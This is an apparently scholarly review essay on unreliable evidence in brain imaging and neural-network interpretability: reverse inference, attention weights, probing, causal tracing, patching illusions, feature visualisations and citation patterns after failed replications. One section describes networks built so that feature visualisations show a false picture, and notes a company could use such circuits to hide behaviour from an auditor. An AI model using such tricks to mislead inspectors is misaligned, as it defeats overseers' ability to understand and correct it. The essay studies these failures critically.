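Reverse inference is reasonable if the region is selective enough, and Poldrack never proposed abandoning it. If a region were 19 times as likely to be active with language as without it, seeing it active would raise the probability that language was involved from 50% to 95%. If only two processes could plausibly explain a result, the inference depends only on how much more often the region responds to one than to the other, so the region doesn't have to be selective in general.

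Other evidence can raise the starting probability. Poldrack discusses a study of moral dilemmas in which researchers inferred emotion from active brain regions and separately found a pattern in response times that suggested emotional conflict. He also thinks reverse inference can suggest hypotheses to test in later experiments.

Some claims about mental states went beyond what brain imaging could support. Poldrack's slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quote claims from 2007 about voters who looked at pictures of politicians. Activity in the insula supposedly showed disgust at John Edwards, and activity in the inferior frontal cortex empathy with Fred Thompson. But the inferior frontal cortex includes Broca's area, which is involved in language, so the voters might have been thinking of words instead.

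Large databases have made it easier to check selectivity. Andy's Brain Book's *Appendix G*, a teaching text, reports that about 20% of studies, across a wide range of experiments, find activity in the anterior cingulate. It recommends looking up a region in Neurosynth, which compiles published results. A search for the amygdala returns more than 1,500 studies, and the first ten cover fear, emotional faces, trustworthiness, and positive and negative feelings.

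These databases have their own weaknesses. BrainMap's categories were coarse, and some comparisons filed under "not language" may have involved silent naming, which would make Broca's area look less selective than it is. The databases can also overrepresent fashionable terms.

Another approach is to train a classifier on activity across many regions or voxels. According to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, such classifiers can be very accurate at tasks such as identifying which picture someone is looking at, but there is little evidence that they work with new laboratories, tasks and participants. Researchers can therefore estimate the strength of a reverse inference instead of guessing, but the estimated strength is often low.

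### Attention weights as reasons

Interpretability researchers had a similar dispute about attention weights. The networks in question give each word of a text a list of numbers and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network bases its answer on the weighted average of the lists. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the darkest as the reasons for the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights show how important each word is to a model's answer, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different answers. They found that neither was generally true. They ranked words by attention and by how much a slight change to each word would affect the output. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks, where 1 means identical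 rankings.

In one negative film review, the network put a high weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the prediction unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The likely reason is that these networks read the whole text before they compute the weights, so each word's list also reflects the words around it. Suppose the lists for three words would give scores of −2.0, −2.1 and −1.9, because all three reflect the review's negative tone. Any set of weights then gives a score between −2.1 and −1.9. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Changing the weights also had a larger effect for hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis.

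In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, ignoring the part of the network that normally computes them. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust while keeping only one output steady.

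They first gave every word the same weight to check whether attention mattered at all. On two news tasks this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, so those tasks could not settle the dispute. On the diabetes records the score dropped from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained full networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. The networks succeeded, but their weights usually couldn't be made as different from the originals as Jain and Wallace's. Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating networks' weights.

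The original weights therefore contain real information about which words are useful for the task. They help a second network, but this too does not show that they are the reason for the first network's answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation from a faithful one, which reflects how the network reached its answer. They agree that researchers who want the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

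Jain and Wallace's experiment doesn't show that the word "waste" was irrelevant. The word may have influenced the answer through the lists of numbers representing its neighbours, even when its own attention weight was close to zero.

### Information that a network encodes but does not use

Probes can do well on networks with random weights. A trained network may also encode a property that plays no part in its answers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task.

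A probe then predicted tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Most of the information about tense came from the word embeddings the networks started with. When those embeddings were random instead, accuracy fell to about 63% for both networks, which is still above chance.

The software that selected the sentences assigned tense labels that agreed with an earlier set in only 89% of cases, so some present-tense sentences were probably included. A synthetic task avoided this problem. Networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted a "c" later in half of the strings at random. Probes still detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance.

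To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's last layer:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property, such as part of speech.
2. Erase from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
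4. Measure how well BERT still predicts words.
5. Repeat step 4 after erasing the same number of random directions, since any damage could hurt the predictions.

BERT originally predicted 94% of words correctly, with the words themselves left visible in the text.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Words predicted after removal | After removing random directions |
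|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe for the start of a phrase did far better than guessing, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information clearly did harm. The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret, because the procedure erased 738 of 768 directions and erasing random directions was almost as damaging.

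Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the last layer. The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing information about where phrases start or end lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than random erasure did.

Erasing a property can also erase others correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the property back to the network as a separate input and retraining the final step. This restored accuracy for part of speech but not for grammatical role. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes a later variation that changes the encoded information instead of deleting it.

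### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that researchers use to locate facts. For example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". When researchers add noise to the words "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time. If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 0.4, the tracing effect is (0.4 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 43%.

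Meng and colleagues used results from causal tracing to decide which layers to edit when they wanted a model to output a different fact. Their editing method, ROME, worked well, which seemed to confirm that the tracing had found where the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit a fact. They traced 652 facts in the language model GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If tracing does show where to edit, an edit should work best where the tracing effect for that fact is largest. At the layer that the ROME editing method normally uses, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

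ROME's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with noise in it, which is the task most similar to tracing itself.

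Tracing can still correctly identify where information is. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions, and they credit tracing with showing that the middle layers matter at the last word of the subject ("Needle" in the example). An edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. That possibility weakens the common argument in interpretability research that a successful edit confirms that researchers found the right component.

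### A patch that opens a new route

Patching can also succeed by making a network do something it doesn't normally do. Researchers sometimes patch a single direction, a particular mixture of units, and leave everything else in the layer alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead with a network of three internal units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and

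output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x.

Only the third unit carries the input to the output, since the first has no effect and the second is always zero. The three units have values (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. A researcher can then patch values from x = 5 into the x = 1 run along the direction that mixes the first two units equally.

The sum of the first two units is 1 in the original run and 5 in the other run. The patch must raise the sum by 4 without changing the difference between the two units, so it adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. A researcher could easily conclude that the first two units carry the input, though neither contributes to the normal computation.

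Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then gives some milk to somebody, so the right answer is "Mary". They trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, to make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the other order. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions cannot affect anything later in the model.

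They compared it with a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. The figures show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
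| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the researchers treated the part that the name-copying attention heads cannot read as disconnected, and removing it made little difference. A null test would have caught the problem in the MLP, since the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones.

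The same mechanism may explain why ROME works in layers where tracing finds no stored fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention on one direction, so the edit can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but credited the original paper with advancing the field.

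The toy network gives the objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of units in that network is arbitrary and that rotating the axes can turn the "illusory" direction into the faithful one. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

A layer that seems inactive might also contain two real signals that cancel out, in which case patching one direction would reveal a signal that was already there. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because similar pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. The dispute over the word "illusion" therefore depends partly on what counts as a natural unit of the network. But the toy example shows that a successful patch doesn't by itself prove that the network normally uses the patched direction.

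### Choosing a test that could refute the claim

A better test is to state the claim first, choose an intervention whose result would differ if the claim were false, and then run it.

| Claim | Intervention | Expected result if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| People use language to solve this puzzle | Have them repeat a syllable aloud while they solve it | They do about as well as with a non-verbal distraction |
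| "Waste" made the network call the review negative | Replace the word and rerun the whole network | The prediction stays the same |
| The network uses phrase boundaries to predict words | Remove that information, and separately remove random directions | Both removals do similar damage |
| Tracing shows which layer to edit | Edit each fact at several layers | Success is unrelated to the tracing effect |
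| The network normally uses this direction | Patch it without its disconnected part | Most of the effect disappears |

Andy's Brain Book notes that brain damage, or magnetic stimulation that briefly disrupts a region, can show whether the region is necessary for a process. But a region that is necessary for language can also be active in many other tasks, so a researcher could not tell from its activity whether someone was using language during a particular scan.

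Redundancy can also make the result of a well-chosen intervention misleading, as it did for the network with two pathways. If a review contains both "waste" and "boring", the prediction might change only when the researcher replaces both words.

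## Why convincing pictures and other rewards help flawed methods spread

People often blame pictures for the spread of flawed methods in brain imaging and interpretability. This explanation combines three separate claims: pictures persuade readers, pictures hide uncertainty, and striking results help researchers' careers. A picture could hide uncertainty from readers it doesn't especially impress, and a journal could reward a striking number presented without a picture. Researchers have tested the first claim most directly, and the evidence that brain images persuade readers is weak.

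### Do brain images persuade readers?

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) gave 156 students three short articles about made-up brain-imaging studies. Each article drew a conclusion that didn't follow from the data. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Every student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text alone, and rated whether the scientific reasoning in each made sense on a scale from 1 to 4. Articles with a brain image got the highest ratings.

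In a second experiment, 128 students gave higher ratings to articles with brain images than to articles with coloured topographical maps, which look just as complicated but less like a brain. In a third, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting criminals with brain scans. Those who saw a brain image beside it agreed more strongly that brain imaging could work as a lie detector. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, which are small to medium by the usual convention.

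Two of these results are weaker than they look. The second experiment's test statistic was 1.85, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. In the first experiment, the bar graph showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain image also showed that television and arithmetic activated similar spots within it. A reader who found the image slightly better evidence of a link was therefore not necessarily being fooled.

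*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications of the BBC article experiment, with 1,971 people in total. The researchers had wanted to build on the original finding but had trouble reproducing it. They chose this experiment because it had produced the largest of the three effects. Only one of the ten replications gave a significant result by itself. In the pooled data, including the original experiment, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment alone. Little of the largest effect therefore remains, but the replications didn't test the comparisons with bar graphs and topographical maps.

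By then other researchers were citing the original paper nearly 40 times a year, and some had exaggerated its findings. Michael and colleagues quote an education journal article saying that brain images make "both educators and scientists" more likely to believe a claim, although the paper's participants were all undergraduates. The claim that brain images are seductive spread much like the findings that the people repeating it were warning about. It rested on a few modest experiments, it sounded plausible, and people who already distrusted brain imaging had a reason to repeat it.

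### Irrelevant neuroscience in words

Adding neuroscience to the text has a more reliable effect. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the explanation. The neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 students on a neuroscience course. It didn't make them more satisfying to 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience included.

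Michael and colleagues repeated the novices' task five times. When they pooled their results with the original, the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. They suggest that a brain image may add so little because the article it accompanies already talks about the brain.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, tested 430 people online and also found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. It did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in their classroom experiment each rated one version of a single explanation from −2 to 2. Here, the good version averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience but only 0.28 with it,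 while the bad version stayed close to zero either way. Because the students rated only one explanation, these results may reflect its wording more than the effect of neuroscience.

The difference between novices and experts matters because researchers decide which methods to adopt. Students rating a news article are not choosing analysis software, and the experts in Weisberg's study were the group least impressed by irrelevant neuroscience. These experiments also add a picture to a claim already made in the text, whereas for someone using a saliency map, the picture is the result. The persuasion experiments therefore neither support nor rule out the idea that researchers adopt a method because its output looks good.

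Convincing pictures are also a problem in interpretability. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a vivid graphic can create a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network. They cite two user studies of saliency maps. In one, the maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures. In the other, the maps only slightly helped people predict a network's output for new images.

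Those studies measured how well people could predict the network, but not how much they trusted it. If the maps don't improve people's predictions but still make them more confident that they understand the network, the maps do harm. To test this, researchers could show people maps from trained and randomised networks and ask how far they would rely on each network. Equal trust in both would be direct evidence that people are responding to the picture alone. The closest result so far is for text. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators saw patterns in the top examples for random directions about as readily as for real neurons.

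### What a threshold hides

The case that pictures hide uncertainty is much stronger, because anyone can compare a picture with the data behind it. Suppose a brain map shows only voxels with a test statistic above 3. A region on the right side reaches 3.1 and its counterpart on the left reaches 2.9. The map shows a coloured patch on the right and nothing on the left, so a reader will naturally conclude that only the right side responds, although the two values are almost the same.

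*Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a group map of an attention task. In one slice, the usual threshold left a single patch of activity in the right parietal lobe. Showing the results below the threshold as well revealed similar but weaker activity on the left and in several other places.

They then constructed three alternative maps that looked identical to the original once they applied the threshold. In one, the left side changed in the opposite direction, in another it did not change, and in the third the patch was one blob amid noise throughout the brain. Each of the four maps would lead to a different conclusion about the brain, but a reader of the standard figure could not tell which one had produced it.

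Their remedy is "transparent thresholding". Voxels that pass the threshold keep their full colour and get an outline, so readers can still see exactly which regions passed. The rest fade as their statistic falls.

A sharp cut-off also makes small differences in the data look large. Taylor and colleagues removed people one at a time from a group of 47. With the cut-off, one removal reduced the number of clusters by 25%, another raised it by 18%, and one cluster vanished and later came back. The faded maps barely changed. Taylor and colleagues also compared maps from nine of the 70 teams that had analysed the same scans. Three teams' maps looked nearly empty with a sharp cut-off. With fading, two of the three showed a weaker version of the pattern most other teams had found, and the third showed almost nothing.

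They conclude that hard thresholds make fMRI look less reproducible than it is. That is a fair criticism of comparing thresholded maps, but both of their comparisons reuse the same scans. Maps of 47 people and of 46 of them will look alike even if every scan contains only noise, and so will maps that several teams make from one data set. The comparisons show that thresholds exaggerate disagreement between analyses, but not whether the faint patterns would reappear in new people.

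Readers may also treat faint colours as findings. A brain image with 50,000 voxels will contain many weak patches by chance, and someone who expects symmetrical activity may well find it among them. Taylor and colleagues answer that the outline still marks what passed the test and that researchers needn't discuss every faint patch. They think the larger danger is treating everything below the threshold as zero.

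Some researchers prefer to publish the usual figure and upload the full map for anyone who wants it. Taylor and colleagues reply that few readers will make the effort. An early draft of their paper left out a famous set of four scatterplots so that readers would have to look it up, but co-authors found even that too annoying.

### How readers misread the salmon

The only figure in the dead salmon study helped to spread a misunderstanding. It showed the coloured voxels before the researchers adjusted for multiple tests, and they reported only in the text that none survived the adjustment. Many people remembered the image of an active dead fish and concluded that fMRI was unreliable, but the study's message was that researchers should use the adjustments they already had.

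In *Brain Scans*, Neuroskeptic complained that writers regularly cited the dead salmon study in general discussions of the limits of fMRI, and that one had put it on the same page as a philosophical discussion of conscious experience. Neuroskeptic had come to see a passing mention of the salmon as a good sign of superficial writing about fMRI.

Since the original scans are lost, Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead salmon and showed the results before and after adjustment. Their faded maps also included the space around the fish, where the noise looked much the same as inside it. A reader can see at once that the coloured patches have nothing to do with the fish's anatomy. Such a figure would plausibly have prevented some of the confusion, but nobody has tested this by giving readers different versions. Headline writers might still have chosen the fish with apparent brain activity,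 because it makes a better story.

### Pictures of what a neuron detects

Feature visualisations, a kind of picture used in neural network research, hide even more. To make one, researchers start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the activation of one unit, such as a neuron. The finished image supposedly shows what the unit detects, so an image that looks like feathers would mean that the unit detects feathers.

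Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which these images were wrong. They took an image classifier with one unit, F, that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an artificial image of the kind that appears during visualisation. They then wired up a new unit, A, so that in effect

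A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, the second term vanishes and A equals D. The new unit responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer and could make the visualisations show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they used a different method to give all 512 units in a layer nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

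A company might add such circuits to hide something from an auditor, but ordinary networks don't contain them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered network. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the level for two photographs of the same category and 0 is the level for photographs of different categories.

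The visualisations scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network's layers, meaning that a cat visualisation was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. They tested only the last-layer units of one network and one way of making the images, so the results may not apply equally to other methods, but the test takes little enough compute to run on each new one.

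They also proved a limit on what any such image can show. Even perfect visualisations show only the inputs that activate a unit most and least. Suppose one unit computes x and another computes x¹⁰, for inputs between 0 and 1. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.8, the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is about 0.11.

The theorem shows that for any rule that predicts a unit's activation from its two extreme images, there is a neural network on which the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint. This worst case does not establish how misleading the images are for typical trained networks, but it does mean that the images alone cannot guarantee anything about the unit's ordinary behaviour.

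### What researchers accept as evidence

If careers reward striking results, we would expect journals and conferences to accept explanation methods on the strength of attractive examples. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced such a method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. In a third of the papers, the only evidence was individual examples that looked reasonable. Another 58% evaluated the method quantitatively, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field where the method would be used.

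The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with a user study stayed at around 20%. But a method can still score well on a measurement just because its explanations look right. In a wider set of 361 papers, Nauta and colleagues list about 60 that compared explanations with what people already knew about the subject, such as where the object is in a photograph, and five that randomised the network's weights to see whether the explanation changed. Adebayo and colleagues introduced that second test to saliency maps only in 2018, and many papers used other tests, such as deleting the highlighted pixels. Even so, a method that always highlights the main object would score well when compared with what people already knew, whatever the network had learned.

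A later count by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, looks far worse. They searched a database for a decade of papers on explainable AI and found 18,254. Only 253 mentioned some kind of human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

The gap between 0.7% and 22% comes at least partly from how the researchers counted. Nauta and colleagues read papers that introduced a method. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers that matched their keywords, so they missed any user study that the title and abstract didn't describe in those words. Their total also includes papers that may have used an existing tool without proposing a new one. The true figure is probably well above 0.7%, though Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount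 would make it only 7%.

Some of the 128 studies were also poor tests. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical mistakes. People can answer such questions without knowing anything about the network, so a good result shows that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful.

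### How rewards could select flawed methods

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Smaldino and McElreath described how bad methods could spread even if every scientist is honest. They simulated a population of laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into each study. Less effort means more studies but also more false positives. Positive results are easier to publish, and laboratories that publish more have more successors, which inherit their methods. Over time, effort declines and a growing share of the published findings is false. In the model, replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

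Suppose, in an invented example, that one hypothesis in ten is true and every laboratory detects 80% of true effects. A careful laboratory runs 10 studies a year with a 5% false positive rate, and a hasty one runs 20 with a 30% rate.

| | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per year | 10 | 20 |
| True positives | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| False positives | 0.45 | 5.4 |
| Publishable results | 1.25 | 7 |
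| Share of those that are false | 36% | 77% |

The hasty laboratory has more than five times as many results to publish. If its students get more of the jobs, its methods will become normal, and those students may sincerely believe this is how to do research.

A flawed interpretability method would spread easily under these conditions. A saliency method that traces edges will produce a presentable picture for any network, so a project that uses it always has something to show. But a researcher who compares a probe with randomised networks may find nothing to report, as Méloux and colleagues did with film reviews.

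Leavitt and Morcos blame the field's habits more than its career incentives. They argue that interpretability researchers rarely state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and that inspecting pictures by eye makes it easy to choose flattering examples, even unintentionally. Stephen Casper, in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), also criticised the reliance on intuition and hand-picked examples. He wanted researchers to judge tools by whether they help with practical tasks, such as finding a flaw planted in a network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that intervention-based work more often makes falsifiable claims but still lacks stable units to intervene on and clear criteria for failure.

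The surveys of explanation papers recorded how researchers evaluate their methods, but not whether researchers with striking pictures received more citations, grants or jobs than those with careful tests, or whether reviewers were more likely to accept their papers. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation shows that certain kinds of rewards would be enough to spread bad methods, but not that interpretability has those rewards. Other causes would produce the same habits. For example, researchers in a new field may show examples because no one has agreed on tests or worked out what else to measure.

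Researchers can also gain by exposing a flaw. Geirhos and colleagues describe a cycle in which one group introduces a method, another publishes its failures, and a third builds an improved version. If such critiques attract enough attention, correcting a flawed method may help a researcher's career, just as introducing one can.

### The case for exploratory pictures

Pictures are still worth making, because they can show differences that summary statistics hide. The four scatterplots that Taylor's co-authors didn't want to look up, known as Anscombe's quartet, have the same summary statistics and correlation but very different patterns of points. Pictures can also expose flawed methods. Eklund and colleagues traced some of their false positives to a large vein after finding that the false activity lay along it in many people.

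Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations for exploration but not confirmation, and always alongside other evidence, such as real images that activate the unit. Leavitt and Morcos also consider intuition essential for forming hypotheses. A researcher can get an idea from a picture and then test it with a different method.

A follow-up test can make even an unreliable source of ideas useful. Suppose researchers get 100 hypotheses from pictures and only 10 are true. A test that detects 80% of true effects and has a 5% false positive rate will pass, on average, 8 of the true hypotheses and 4.5 of the 90 false ones. Among the hypotheses that pass, 64% are true, up from 10% before the test. This only works if the researchers run the test on new data and the test can fail when the hypothesis is false, which rules out using another picture made by the same method.

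## How far published corrections change citations and practice

Once someone shows that a published finding or method is wrong, other researchers should cite the flawed work less, mention the criticism when they do cite it, and stop using the method. Any of these can happen without the others. A laboratory can switch to a stricter threshold but keep citing old papers that used a loose one, and a paper can lose citations only because fewer researchers are studying its topic.

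Most of the evidence on citations comes from psychology, where researchers have repeated hundreds of published experiments and failed to reproduce many of the results. The evidence on practice comes mainly from surveys of fMRI papers.

### Citations after a failed replication

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers whose results other researchers later failed to reproduce. They modelled how citations to these papers rise and fall with age to estimate how many each paper would have received without the failed replication. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% fewer than the estimated 24.1. The gap grew over time, and the model's coefficients imply a shortfall well above 14% after several years.

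Other studies found no clear decline in citations after failed replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, followed 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles from 2008. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, compared up to 142 replicated economics papers with others that had gained citations at about the same rate until the replication appeared.

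| | Comparison for papers that failed to replicate | Change in citations after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | The same papers' expected citations | 14% fewer |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | Papers that replicated | No significant change |
| Von Hippel | Papers that replicated | 5–9% fewer, not significant |
| Coupé and Reed | Other papers with similar earlier citations | No evidence of a decline |

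Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, but the gap existed before anyone had tried to replicate them. After the replications, it narrowed by about 1.2 citations a year, which could easily be chance. They suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting results. Experts who bet on the replications had predicted fairly well which papers would fail, so some readers could probably see the weaknesses from the start.

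The four results conflict less than they seem to. Von Hippel's estimate of 5–9% is not far from 14%, and it may have missed statistical significance only because the sample was small. Clark and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 100 papers with failed replications for an 80% chance of detecting the immediate drop, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had 40. Their citation counts also end in 2019, a year after the last of the three projects appeared, whereas Clark and colleagues counted until the end of 2022. If the decline builds slowly, a short follow-up will miss most of it.

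Clark and colleagues had no comparison group. Psychologists heard much criticism of their field's methods during the 2010s. If they began to cite older experiments less in general, Clark and colleagues would have mistakenly attributed that decline to the failed replications. Comparing failed with successful replications avoids much of that problem.

The economics result is harder to attribute to a short follow-up, since most of the papers had at least five years of citations after the replication. One possible reason for it is that Coupé and Reed counted as a replication any study that set out to check an earlier one, including new analyses of the same data. Readers may see a reanalysis as one side of an argument rather than a refutation.

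None of these studies found a change nearly as large as the change in belief that a failed replication can justify. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, cite an estimate for one large psychology project. The typical hypothesis had a 56% probability of being true before the replications, which should have fallen to 6% after a failed replication and risen to 98% after a successful one. Citations are only a rough guide to belief, but a researcher who thought a finding had a 6% chance of being true would probably cite it much less often than before.

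A larger study may narrow the range of estimates. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) uses a database of more than 1,000 replications from different fields to compare matched controls with papers that failed to replicate. The results were still preliminary in May 2026.

### How often citing papers mention the failure

Some researchers cite a refuted study to criticise it, so opinion of a study can change without lowering its citation count. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore read a sample of later papers citing work that had failed to replicate, and found that only 12% acknowledged the failure. Von Hippel found that fewer than 3% of the articles citing the original studies also cited the replication.

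Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, studied citations in four cases where a replication provided far stronger evidence than the original study. One was ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. The classic 1998 experiment had 67 participants and reported a very large effect. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran a related experiment on 2,141 people and found almost no effect. The share of citations to the classic paper that were favourable was 79% before the replication and 77% afterwards. Only 20% of the articles that cited the classic paper in 2017 also cited the replication, and 18% did in 2019.

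Researchers responded more to a replication of the facial feedback effect, the idea that a person's expression influences their feelings. Among articles citing the original study, the share that also mentioned the replication rose from 13% to 41%. Favourable citations of the original fell from 88% to 78%, and unfavourable ones rose from 0% to 7%.

The ego depletion replication copied its procedure from a less famous experiment published in 2014. Among articles published after the replication, more than 88% of those that cited the 2014 paper also cited the replication, compared with about a fifth of those that cited the classic paper. The 2014 paper had only 36 citations, probably from specialists who followed the debate, while many who cited the classic paper may have wanted a familiar reference for a passing remark.

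A researcher may have good reasons to keep believing the original study, because a replication can be flawed too. Hardwicke and colleagues found such reasons in only 31 of the 60 articles that cited both studies and still cited the original favourably. Across all the articles that cited both, they found 58 arguments in defence of an original study, 45 of which were based on differences in method or on special conditions under which the effect appears.

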